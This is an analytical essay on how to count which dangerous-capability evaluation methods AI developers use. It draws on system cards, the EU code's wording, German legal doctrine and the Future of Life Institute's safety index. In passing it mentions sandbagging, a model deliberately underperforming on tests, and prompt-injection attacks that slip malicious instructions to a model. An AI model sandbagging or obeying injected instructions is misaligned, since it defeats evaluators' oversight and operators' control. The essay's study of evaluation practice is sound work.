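# Measuring industry adoption of AI evaluation methods from system cards, safety frameworks and Frontier Model Forum publications

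## Why adoption of evaluation methods is counted, and from which documents

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or act outside human control. An evaluation method is one way of running such a test: a set of exam-style questions, a staged hacking exercise, an attempt by experts to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), or a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. European law defines the duty to test with phrases such as "state of the art" and "best practice" rather than a fixed list of methods that every developer must use, so someone has to find out which methods the field uses. One way is to count the methods that developers describe in their published documents.

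Suppose a regulator is examining a developer that released a model without running a human uplift trial. The developer's lawyers present a table showing that three of ten comparable firms report having run one, and argue that the trial is plainly not standard. A critic uses the same table to argue that three firms have shown the trial can be done. Which argument is stronger depends on the legal wording and on what the table counted, since some of the other seven firms may have run the trial without reporting it.

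Published tables already compare developers' practices with the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets what eight developers reported about one part of their testing beside the code's wording on it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects passages from company documents that match an earlier draft of the code. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It presents these as evidence of industry precedent and says it makes no finding on legal compliance. That distinction is sensible, but lawyers who need a precedent may still use the passages to argue compliance.

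### The wording of the European code

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (reproduced in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). These are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

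A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that sign can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the code, while others must show it by other means. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with dangerous capabilities. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the Commission's list, so half of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's table have not signed the chapter that the table uses to compare them.

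The key provision on testing is Measure 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It commits signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk. Its examples of methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it). No signatory has to use all of these methods.

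Two appendices set out how well a developer must test a model. Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that results must be accurate within the test setting, give a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible by others. Appendix 3.1 doesn't use the phrase "state of the art", which returns in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation. Elicitation is bringing out everything a model can do through better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model or being fooled by sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Their elicitation must at least match what a capable misuser could get out of the model and the conditions in which they expect people to use it.

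A developer can therefore choose a sound method and still fall short by giving the model too little time or too few tools. A tick for "hacking exercise" in a table provides some evidence about Measure 3.2 but almost none about Appendix 3.2.

The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as best at assessing and reducing those risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A count of adopters is therefore evidence about best practice but does not measure the state of the art. The code's central duty on evaluation uses "state of the art", the more demanding term.

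Under that duty, the count is still useful, mostly for showing that a developer falls short. If nearly every provider accepts a method as best practice and one developer omits it without using something better, that developer fails to meet best practice and therefore also falls short of the state of the art, which is a higher standard by definition. A developer that does what most of its peers do has shown only that it meets best practice. The lawyers in the example above therefore cannot win under Measure 3.2 merely by pointing to seven firms that reported no trial.

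Developers have a better argument in the second paragraph of Measure 3.2, which requires methods that are "appropriate" for the model and the risk. Under the glossary, best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative can each count as appropriate. A developer could claim that it need only follow best practice when choosing a method, and that "state of the art" governs how well it carries out the method it chose. But in the chapter's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The recital seems to defeat the argument in most cases, though it leaves some room for models whose risk is plainly low.

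Even for best practice, a count has two weaknesses. The definition depends on what providers accept as best, but a firm may run a test because it is cheap or because customers expect to see the score. The group is also small. The chapter's chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. With so few, a single firm changes the share of adopters by about 7 to 20 percentage points, and including or excluding DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud can turn a majority into a minority. The glossary refers to providers, not signatories, so a firm's refusal to sign does not settle whether it belongs in the group.

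Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the code explains how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art. They argue that scientific discussion among scholars, civil society and independent experts should settle this, rather than provider practice alone. They propose three criteria: a measure must be feasible for developers to adopt, its burden must be proportionate to its benefit, and outsiders must be able to check the claims made for it. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that worked on the memo, wants the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, to keep a register of qualifying measures. These are proposals, not law. Under them, a count of adopters has only the modest use of showing that a measure is feasible. If three firms ran an uplift trial,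 that is good evidence that a fourth could have, and it hardly matters for this purpose how many did not.

### Three levels in German technology law

German lawyers have worked with the same problem for decades, using a scale from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had sued over its licence, and the lower court doubted whether parliament had set clear enough criteria for such a plant. The Constitutional Court upheld the statute, reasoning that rigid rules in a changing field would hold back safety. Its ruling also set out the scale, which distinguishes three ways a law can refer to technology.

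The lowest level, the generally recognised rules of technology, covers methods that most practitioners accept and that have been proven in practice. Showing that a method is commonly used, and that practitioners use it because they think it is sound, is almost enough to show that it meets this level.

The next level up is the state of the art, which covers advanced methods that leading experts trust to achieve the law's aim, whether or not most firms use them. Common use is helpful evidence, but it is no longer required.

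The highest level, the state of science and technology, includes the latest scientific knowledge. Common use does not matter at this level, because a precaution can be necessary even if nobody has applied it yet.

The court openly acknowledged the trade-off. At the lowest level, judges and officials can simply find out what most practitioners think, but the standard lags behind the technology. The middle level removes the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. This partly explains the appeal of counting adopters, which is the easy method of proof and belongs to the lowest level.

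energie | wasser-praxis' *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in a German trade journal for gas and water engineers, spells out whose opinion matters at each step. For the generally recognised rules it is the prevailing view of everyone concerned, including users, consumers and public authorities. For the state of the art it is the prevailing view of leading specialists. So even at the lowest level the relevant circle is wider than the firms that a regulator supervises, and in this respect the European glossary, with its "accepted amongst providers", is narrower than the German rule it resembles.

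Practice still matters at the middle level, the state of the art. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advises that one can identify the state of the art from existing standards or from examples that have worked in practice. One well-documented success may therefore be stronger evidence at this level than unexplained ticks for a majority of developers.

Methods also move down the scale as they spread. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, cites a German industry association's account in which a measure starts as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into a generally recognised rule as more firms adopt it, and eventually drops out of use. On that account, a very high count is somewhat ambiguous evidence that a method is state of the art, because it may mean that the method is excellent or that newer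 methods have overtaken it.

How well the scale fits European law is open to dispute. Schmitz argues that it works for EU rules on IT security and for any field of technology, because the court did not tie it to a particular field. The 2005 article was more sceptical about European law at the time, because no generally recognised rules existed across all member states. That objection applies less to a handful of AI developers that sell the same models in every country. Even so, the scale does not match the code exactly. "Best practice" is close to the lowest German level, but "the forefront of relevant research" sounds closer to the highest level than to the middle one. The feasibility criterion that Eder and colleagues propose would place that phrase lower on the scale.

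### The documents

Three kinds of public document supply most of the material for a count.

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes how the developer tested that model and what it found. Some firms call it a model card or a model report. Its readers are customers, researchers, journalists and, increasingly, officials.

A safety framework, also written by the developer, is a policy on which severe risks the firm will test for, which results would count as alarming, and what the firm will do in response. Developers write it before building the models it will apply to and revise it from time to time. It is meant for governments and the public as much as for their own staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives a hypothetical developer's version in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with sections on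 the content of model reports and on who inside the firm is responsible for risk. METR says it does not believe this example is state of the art. Some developers also publish framework reports, which describe how they applied the policy to a particular model. US state laws now require some of this reporting.

The third kind of document comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body through which several large developers publish shared guidance. Its papers are not tied to model releases. They describe, for other developers, outside testers and policymakers, how the member firms think a particular kind of testing should be done. Schmitz warns that industry associations in IT security have an interest in winning approval for what they already consider best practice, which may not be the state of the art. The same warning applies to the FMF.

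Under the chapter, signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report, which is the fullest of the documents but which people counting adoption will normally not see. It must contain all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers have to publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore check what a developer did in far more detail than anyone who works from published documents.

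### What "adoption" can mean

People who cite a count tend to say that so many firms have "adopted" a method. The word covers at least five different facts about a developer:

1. It knows of the method.
2. It has committed itself to using the method.
3. It has run the method on a model.
4. It has reported in public that it did so.
5. It lets the result decide whether, or how, it releases the model.

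Firms can adopt a method such as the uplift trial in different senses. One firm's biosecurity staff may have read every published trial but never run one. Another firm may have promised a trial in its framework for models above some threshold, but not yet built such a model. A third may have run a trial but left it out of the system card because the details looked dangerous to publish or the result was embarrassing. A fourth may have run and reported a trial, but only after management had set the release date.

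Public documents vary in how well they show whether a firm knows of a method, uses it or has committed to it. An FMF paper is decent evidence that the member firms, as a group, know of a method, but poor evidence that any particular member uses it, because readers usually can't tell from a joint text which firm does what. A safety framework is the natural place to look for commitments, but its exact wording matters, because a firm may promise to run a method or only list it among those it may use.

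A system card fully establishes only that a developer reported a test. Its claim that the test was run is usually credible, because a false statement in a prominent document would harm the developer if discovered, but outsiders can seldom check it. Omission is much weaker evidence that a test was not run, since developers have no general duty to mention the tests they run in a system card. Most counts of "adoption" are therefore counts of reported use, even if their titles suggest otherwise.

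Whether a test result affects a firm's decision is the hardest thing to see from outside. A framework may name a threshold in advance, and a system card may state that the model stayed below it, but these statements don't show whether the firm would have held the model back or moved the threshold if the model had crossed it. Measure 7.2 of the chapter requires signatories to describe how they decided to go ahead, but that description belongs in the Model Report for the AI Office. This limits the use of a count in a legal argument. Under the glossary, best practice depends on what providers accept as best, and a firm that holds back a model because of a test result shows that it accepts the test far more clearly than a firm that publishes the score.

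## Counts from system cards

To count reported use, a researcher has to choose the developers, a model for each, the documents to read and a cut-off date. The researcher also needs a coding rule for what a document must contain for a method to be counted. For a hacking test called Cybench, the rule might be that the developer names the test and states that it ran it on the chosen model. The researcher then reads the documents, fills in a grid of developers against methods and adds up each column. Each of these decisions can change the total, and readers can't infer the decisions from the total alone.

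The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good source for trying this out. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators of safety practice. Institute staff gather evidence into grading sheets, which a panel of seven outside experts uses to grade the companies. The panellists weigh the evidence as they see fit, so it is hard to trace a grade back to particular tests. The sheets are more useful for counting because many of their entries name specific tests. For each company, the institute chose one flagship model and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the company's own documents. It looked for tests that companies had run and excluded those they had only promised.

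The table below draws on the three sheets that cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and human uplift trials. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, partly from images. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. MLE-Bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions.

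| Developer and flagship model | VCT | Cybench | Any hacking exercise | RE-Bench or MLE-Bench | Human uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but has its own research tasks | None for this model; two for Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Not by name; a related SecureBio set | – | Yes | MLE-Bench | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | – | Yes | RE-Bench | In one sheet but not another |
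| Meta, Muse Spark | – | Yes, in the elicitation sheet only | Yes | MLE-Bench | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes, text questions only | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | – | CyberGym, as a performance score | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Total on a strict reading** | **3** | **3** | **5** | **3** | **0** |

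A dash means that the sheets contain no mention. The entries follow the Future of Life Institute's reading of the companies' documents, which is inconsistent in places. The institute lists Cybench for Meta under elicitation but omits it from Meta's cybersecurity entry. For Anthropic, it gives the Cybench measure as pass@10 (success in at least one of ten attempts) in one line and as pass@1 (success on a single attempt) in the next. A lawyer relying on one of these cells would want to check the system card itself, though the card would not settle whether the company's claims are true. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and has to assume that companies' reports are truthful.

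### How broadly to define the method

Five developers report a hacking exercise of some kind, but only three report Cybench. The other two, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not appear to test less. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, 15 simulated networks that the model had to attack from end to end, and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software with strong defences. Google DeepMind used 50 challenges covering four hacking skills, plus a newer and harder set that imitates complete multi-stage attacks. Counting only Cybench penalises both firms for using other tests, some of which look harder.

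The broad category has the opposite fault. xAI qualifies with Cybench and a question set on hacking knowledge, and OpenAI qualifies with everything just listed. The count of five in nine shows that five firms did something in this area, but not how much effort each made.

The count in the biology column also depends on how broadly a method is defined. Three developers report the VCT by name. The count rises to four if OpenAI's 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio, are treated as the same method, and to five with Meta if any biological or chemical test counts. In AI research, one developer reports RE-Bench and two report MLE-Bench. Four report some test of AI research ability, counting Anthropic's own tasks, such as training a language model and writing a compiler.

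Measure 3.2 of the European code lists kinds of method rather than specific tests, so a developer does not breach it merely by skipping Cybench. For that measure, it is therefore more useful to count the kinds of method each developer uses, with a minimum standard for each kind. A workable standard for hacking exercises would require that the model had tools, acted on a computer system and tried to exploit a weakness in it, and that the developer reported how well it did. The institute's evidence shows that all five firms meet this standard, which would exclude a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge.

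A loose coding rule can count an uplift trial where the institute recorded none. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate human participants. The study compared the model's effect on their beliefs with a baseline that did not involve AI, and the largest odds ratio was 3.6, where 1 would mean no difference. A loose rule would count this as an uplift trial because it has human subjects and a comparison without AI. But the participants were the targets of the manipulation, whereas in an uplift trial participants attempt the harmful task themselves. It is better to leave the study out of the uplift count and record it in a separate column.

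### Why the developer ran the test

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute records the score but says it is unrelated to risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same benchmark, with 1,507 tasks, as part of assessing how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 might be.

Whether to count Z.ai depends on the legal question. Best practice under the code depends on what providers accept. Z.ai should not count towards best practice, because it advertises its hacking score as a sign of coding skill and so has not accepted the test as a way to assess risk. But the score is strong evidence that a developer of Z.ai's size could reasonably run such a test, since Z.ai has already run one.

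Firms that test for risk also use the results differently. Google DeepMind treats RE-Bench as a leading indicator for two thresholds in its safety framework, so a high score has a stated consequence. Anthropic reports its AI research tasks only as supporting material. It based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the relevant threshold on the trend in its models' general capability and on the judgement of the officer in charge of its framework, who considered how staff were using the model. xAI published results for Grok 4.1 without assigning the model to a risk tier.

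Recording only whether a system card includes an evaluation hides how the developer used the result, which matters more than whether the developer chose RE-Bench or MLE-Bench. Researchers measuring accepted practice could record whether the developer presented each result as a performance score, as background evidence or as an input to a decision about a threshold. System cards often contain enough detail for this.

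### Which documents, and from which months

In its sheet on human uplift trials, the institute found no new trial on any of the nine flagship models. The same sheet lists two trials that Anthropic had run for Claude Opus 4.6, so the count does not show that nobody in the industry runs them. One assessed whether AI models could serve as an "expert creative biologist". In the other, experts with doctorates tried to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus.

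Google's result depends on which document the reader consults. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute cites a single page of the model card and takes most of the detail from a longer framework report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, to which the card refers readers. That report includes preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. The institute includes this trial in its sheet on dangerous capability evaluations, but in its sheet on uplift trials it enters "not mentioned" for the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and describes the trial as done previously.

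Both entries are defensible, but they follow different rules. The total is zero if only a flagship's own card counts, one if a framework report that the card refers to also counts, and two if trials on earlier models count. OpenAI might bring the total to three, because the institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial "since the release of GPT-5's system card", which leaves it unclear whether that card contained one.

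A short window favours tests that a firm can easily rerun on every release, such as question sets, over trials that need volunteers and a laboratory. Looking back over several models makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a firm uses a method at all, but an old trial is much weaker evidence about whether the firm tested a particular model. For example, a finding that novices gained little from Gemini 2.5 Pro would not give much reassurance about a far more capable successor.

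More than one firm could also claim the Panoplia trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, co-funded and coordinated it. Google can claim it because a Google model was included. Any other firm whose model was included could do the same, and every member of the forum could say that it had helped to pay. Unless the coding rule covers joint work, the same trial could be counted once or half a dozen times.

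Keyword searches can miscount the methods used on a model, so accurate counts require reading the system cards. Anthropic describes its general process as including uplift trials, but its list of what it did for Opus 4.7 does not include them. A search for "uplift trials" would wrongly count them as used on this model.

The choice of model also matters. When the institute chose Opus 4.7, Anthropic already had a more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute's introduction describes as finding thousands of unknown software flaws. A count meant to show how firms test their most dangerous models would have started with Mythos. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes, so its ticks apply to a slightly different model from the one customers received.

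Finally, system cards change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three dates that month. The revisions corrected scores on a health benchmark after OpenAI found a misconfigured test, updated some alignment evaluations, and added appendices on two further models and an agent product. Two people who read the card three weeks apart could record its contents differently without either making a mistake, so anyone counting evaluation methods should save a dated copy.

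Any such table also goes out of date quickly. The institute's table covers early June 2026, and *AI #195*, a newsletter Zvi published in November 2026, lists newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

### Which developers to divide by

Five of the nine companies publish detailed test results for dangerous capabilities. All five report a hacking exercise, which is 100% of that group and 56% of all nine. For the VCT, for Cybench and for the two AI research benchmarks, the share is 60% of the five or 33% of the nine. Two readers of the same documents could therefore reasonably put the use of hacking tests at a third of developers or at all of them, depending on which companies they count and how broadly they define a hacking test.

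Excluding the four silent firms from the denominator assumes that they test about as much as the others, while including them as "no" assumes that they don't test at all. Silence is especially weak evidence that the three Chinese companies don't test. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them, and it suggests that these companies' few voluntary safety commitments may partly reflect different expectations from regulators.

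In a legal argument, the law should determine which companies to include, and the code's group is providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The institute chose its nine companies for a public scorecard. It considered leaderboard positions in April 2026 and continued investment, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. These rules are sensible for a scorecard, but they leave out Amazon and Microsoft, which have both signed the code.

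The signatories of the chapter on safety and security would make a poor denominator, because signing doesn't reliably indicate what a company publishes. Five of the nine companies have signed: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Four of those five (80%) report a hacking exercise. But counting only signatories excludes Meta, which published one of the more detailed reports, and includes Mistral, for which the institute found no dangerous capability tests. A company could also leave the denominator by refusing to sign.

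### What changed between two editions

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies, not including Mistral. Its sheet on dangerous capabilities is laid out much like the summer edition's, so the two allow a rough comparison over about half a year. The figures below use only these capability sheets, so they show two users of Cybench in summer instead of three.

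| Method | Winter 2025, of eight | Summer 2026, of nine |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, by name | 2 (25%) | 3 (33%) |
| Cybench, by name | 2 (25%) | 2 (22%) |
| RE-Bench or MLE-Bench | 2 (25%) | 3 (33%) |
| Any test of AI research ability | 3 (38%) | 4 (44%) |
| Any hacking exercise | 4 or 5 (50% or 63%) | 5 (56%) |

Most of these changes are less significant than they seem. Cybench fell three percentage points because the institute added Mistral to the list, not because any developer stopped using the benchmark. The VCT gained a user because Google's entry changed from VMQA, a SecureBio set, to the VCT. Google may have switched tests, or only the name may have changed.

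Meta accounts for the rise in AI research tests. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta claimed to have run expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with chemical or biological attacks, but gave no details of the methods or scope. The institute recorded nothing from Meta on AI research. By the summer, Meta had published a long report on Muse Spark, and the institute cited passages between pages 15 and 70. They cover laboratory troubleshooting, hacking, AI research and loss of control, along with the tools Meta gave the model and comparisons with other models.

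The two sheets don't show whether Meta adopted new methods in between. For chemistry and biology, Meta said both times that it had tested, so counting bare statements would show no change, while counting only descriptions of the method would show a new adopter. For AI research, Meta may have started testing or may only have started reporting. The table therefore shows a trend in disclosure, an unknown part of which reflects a change in testing.

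The hacking row has the same problem in reverse. In winter, Meta described building challenges to see whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and exploit vulnerabilities, but it didn't name a test. The share fell by the summer if that description counts, and rose slightly if it doesn't.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Individual tests change much faster than these totals suggest. The institute's winter summary lists six kinds of biological test that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of them reappear for Opus 4.7: long virology tasks, the VCT, and a test of whether the model can design DNA that evades the screening of orders. The other three are missing from the Opus 4.7 list, which has two new entries. OpenAI's turnover was greater. Of six AI research and engineering tests for GPT-5, only MLE-Bench and an internal set of questions about real research bottlenecks appear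 under the same names for GPT-5.5.

One common reason is saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This matters more for dangerous capabilities, because developers use hard tests mainly to rule out danger. If a model fails at tasks that a real attacker would have to manage, the developer has some ground for thinking that it would not help an attacker much. Once the model passes nearly everything, the developer can no longer make that argument. The high score does not show that the model is dangerous either, since the test may have been too easy, so the developer needs a harder one.

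Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 96% of its 35-challenge subset of Cybench on a single attempt, and acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this type. GPT-5.5 also saturated OpenAI's own capture-the-flag set. If both firms dropped these tests from their next system cards, a count would show two developers abandoning capture-the-flag exercises, even though both would still see a need for hacking tests and be looking for harder ones.

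In the card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports withdrawing two tests of prompt injection (attacks that slip malicious instructions to a model, for instance in a web page it reads) because recent models had saturated them. It still tests for prompt injection, now with an automated attacker. Astra already scores 99.99% on the part of this newer test that covers users trying to override the system operator's instructions, so OpenAI may well withdraw that part too.

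Models can reach the maximum score on newer hacking tests just as quickly. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Neither test appears in the institute's summer capability sheets. A reader who compared cards only by test name might therefore never see ExploitBench widely used, since at least one developer's model had already reached the maximum.

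A low count for a named test can thus mean that the test is new, unpopular or saturated, and the difference matters to a lawyer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by counting kinds of test as well as names, and by recording a withdrawal as a separate entry, with the developer's reason, instead of leaving the cell blank. This only works when developers explain why they dropped a test, as OpenAI did here. Otherwise, researchers can only guess that the test was saturated.

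### Larger samples

With nine developers, each firm accounts for 11 percentage points, so a larger sample would be useful. Two studies have one, but neither can simply replace the small table.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 183 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 entirely from the developers, and 18 were developers' comparisons of their own models with others'. The researchers built their list of models from public indexes, leaderboards and monitoring projects. They then searched each developer's website for technical reports, cards, blog posts and press releases, using set keywords for each topic, and scored what they found on a standard scale. They also interviewed developers.

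The study scored seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. Developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and they became less informative over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Developers said in the interviews that such disclosures tend to get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them.

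The decline is the most useful finding for anyone who counts adopters. Meta's reporting improved, but developers in this much larger sample covered some topics less fully than they once had. A practice that looks established in one year's cards may be reported less a few years later.

However, the study has no figures for the methods in the table above. Reuel and colleagues read joint evaluation reports from bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, but left them out of the numbers because they mostly concern subjects such as biosecurity. The study also counts model releases, including official variants such as a chat version of a base model, so a company that releases many models weighs more than one that releases few. This works for studying what users can find out about the models on offer, but not for a legal test based on what providers accept, because the 186 reports don't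 represent 186 independent decisions about how to test.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) sorted the contents of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its performance metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias, though often in little depth. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

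The middle grade, "mentioned only", is worth borrowing. Under it, Meta's chemical and biological testing would have moved from "mentioned only" to "detailed" between the two editions of the index, with no need to decide whether a bare statement counts as adoption. The 65% figure is less useful because Hugging Face cards cover models of all kinds and sizes, most of which would never fall under a duty to test for systemic risk.

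The same study found 947 different section headings in the 100 cards. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 names, and information on evaluation under 52. An automated count that searched for one standard heading would miss much of this information and record it as absent.

Mamirov and colleagues tried to get round this with language models. For a separate set of 50 models, their system searched the web for evidence on each item in a scoring scheme, and three language models then graded the evidence by majority vote. It all cost less than three dollars, so the count can be repeated every time a card changes. But the graders receive only the search results, so "absent" can mean that the developer published nothing or that the search missed it. The study cites the variety of models the system handled as validation, but agreement with careful human readers would be a better test.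 The scheme also shows signs of haste, since the text refers to 23 items and the published table lists 36.

Deception was the largest gap, with the 50 models together losing 148 points on it. It is worth 4 points per model, so if all 50 models were scored on it, they lost about three-quarters of the 200 available points. By the same calculation, they lost 62% of the points for hallucination and 58% of those for child safety.

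More surprisingly, the study places xAI among the leaders, with a score of about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave xAI a D- for risk assessment and Anthropic a C+. The two results are compatible because developers earn points in the automated score for covering a topic, including topics unrelated to danger, such as the model's architecture and release date, while the panel judged how rigorous the risk testing was. xAI gets two ticks in the table above just for naming the VCT and Cybench in its card, and the ticks don't show whether it ran those tests in a similar way to Anthropic.

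## Whether developers that name the same test use the same method

Finding out whether two developers ran a test the same way requires comparing their reports in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers only benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and leaves out red-teaming and human uplift trials.

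The comparison covers three public reports on frontier models, each from a different company that had promised to test for these risks, and each detailed enough to compare. The sample was limited to three for practical reasons. These selection rules favour the most open companies, since some others had published no report on their flagship model, or one too thin to compare. The differences found are therefore among the companies with the best reporting, and a wider sample would probably show larger ones.

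### Three reports against one checklist

Reed and colleagues compared each report with STREAM, a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It measures how fully a developer describes a test, so a bad test can score well if the description is thorough.

The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if humans graded the answers and three others only if a model did, and there is a similar choice for baselines. Counting only one set of alternatives in each case gives 23, the total Reed and colleagues use in their results.

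For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked the report against the criteria, noting the passages that supported each mark. A report partly met a criterion if it contained everything on a list of minimum details, and fully met it if it also had all or most of a longer list. If a company said it had left something out for security reasons, the researchers accepted an outside party's confirmation instead. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one of them had time to read the Gemini report before the meeting. The researchers then sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

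Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. The total of 16 combines the best results from all three reports, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test in the o3 report but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

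The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic described a set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing one, so readers can't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or planning. Without a full account of elicitation, readers can't confirm from any of these reports that two developers ran a test the same way, though they can sometimes tell that the methods differed.

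### One virology test, two formats

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT, SecureBio's virology test, among the three most common public biology benchmarks in the labs' evaluations, and all three reports included some form of it. A search for the name can still miss the test, because Anthropic lists it as "Multimodal virology" in the contents of the Claude Opus 4 card.

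The test comes in two formats. In the single-answer format, the model picks the one correct answer from a list. In the multiple-response format, as SecureBio defines it, the model has to select all the correct answers. If a question offers five statements, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time in the single-answer format but only about 3% of the time in the multiple-response format, where there are 31 possible selections. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all five right on only about a third of the questions.

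OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the single-answer format, with an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. Anthropic used the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's o3 report, so it is hard to fault OpenAI for using the single-answer format.

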